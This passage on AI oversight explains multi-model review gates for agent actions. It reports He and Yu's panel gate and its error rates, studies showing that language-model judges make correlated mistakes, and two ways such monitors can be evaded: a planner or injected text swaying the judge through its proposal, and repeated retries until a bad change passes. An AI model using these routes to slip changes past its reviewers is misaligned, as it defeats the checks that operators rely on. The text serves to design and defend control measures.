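A rule can't detect that a folder called "active" holds the last good backup, but a language model that reads the context might. A gate built by He and Yu uses several language models to review each proposed change to a cloud system. The models take different roles, such as security auditor or database administrator. The software weights their votes by past reliability, and certain roles can veto a dangerous change. Riskier proposals go to larger panels of up to seven models. The reviewers can't change anything themselves, and a separate program carries out the change only after verifying their signed votes.

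He and Yu tested the system on invented scenarios.

| Gate | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| One model reviewing its own proposal | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Panel of copies of one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Panel of different models and roles | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The mixed panel typically took between 1.5 and 4.1 seconds, a delay that a cloud system or web shop can usually tolerate. Its 0.3% rate amounts to about two approvals in 600 trials. The comparison somewhat favors the mixed panel, because it could draw on two leading models while the panel of copies used a small, fast one, so some of the improvement may come from better reviewers rather than from their variety. He and Yu also generated the scenarios from templates and checked the labels themselves.

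The benefit is larger when the reviewers make different mistakes. In He and Yu's simulation, the mixed panel approved 0.1% of unsafe changes when the reviewers' errors were independent, 0.8% at a correlation of 0.5 and 8.4% when the errors were fully correlated.

Other studies suggest that real models are far from independent. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested four language-model judges and a set of fixed rules on 1,119 agent actions, and calculated how many independent layers each pair was worth. Two judges were worth about 1.2 to 1.4 layers. If each judge misses 10% of bad actions, an independent pair would miss 1%, but a pair worth 1.3 layers would miss about 5%. A judge paired with the fixed rules was worth 1.86 to 2.09 layers, close to full independence, although the advantage was smaller on one outside collection where every layer missed most of the bad actions.

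Adding more judges helps less when their errors are correlated. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine did worse than its best member because the others mostly repeated each other's errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, so the problem may grow as models improve. Reading a model's internal state instead of its answer doesn't remove the problem. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) trained probes to do this on 15 models and found that the probes were more accurate than the answers, but their errors were at least as correlated.

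A model-based gate also violates Wan and colleagues' conditions in a way that rules don't. The judge has to read the planner's proposal and reasons, so the planner, or an attacker whose text the planner has copied, can influence the verdict. He and Yu list this among the attacks on their system. Retries are also a risk. If a panel wrongly approves 0.3% of bad changes and its errors are independent across attempts, a planner that tries 50 bad changes has a 14% chance of getting at least one through.

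The safest way to use a judge is therefore to let it reject actions that the fixed limits allow, but never approve actions that they forbid. In the shop, the fixed limits would still allow only prices from €27.00 to €32.30, and the judge could reject a price in that range because the supplier's list looks wrong. A judge that can only shrink the certified set can't weaken the bound, even if an attacker controls it completely. Its mistakes would block some good price changes, which the owner can tolerate as long as the fallback is safe.
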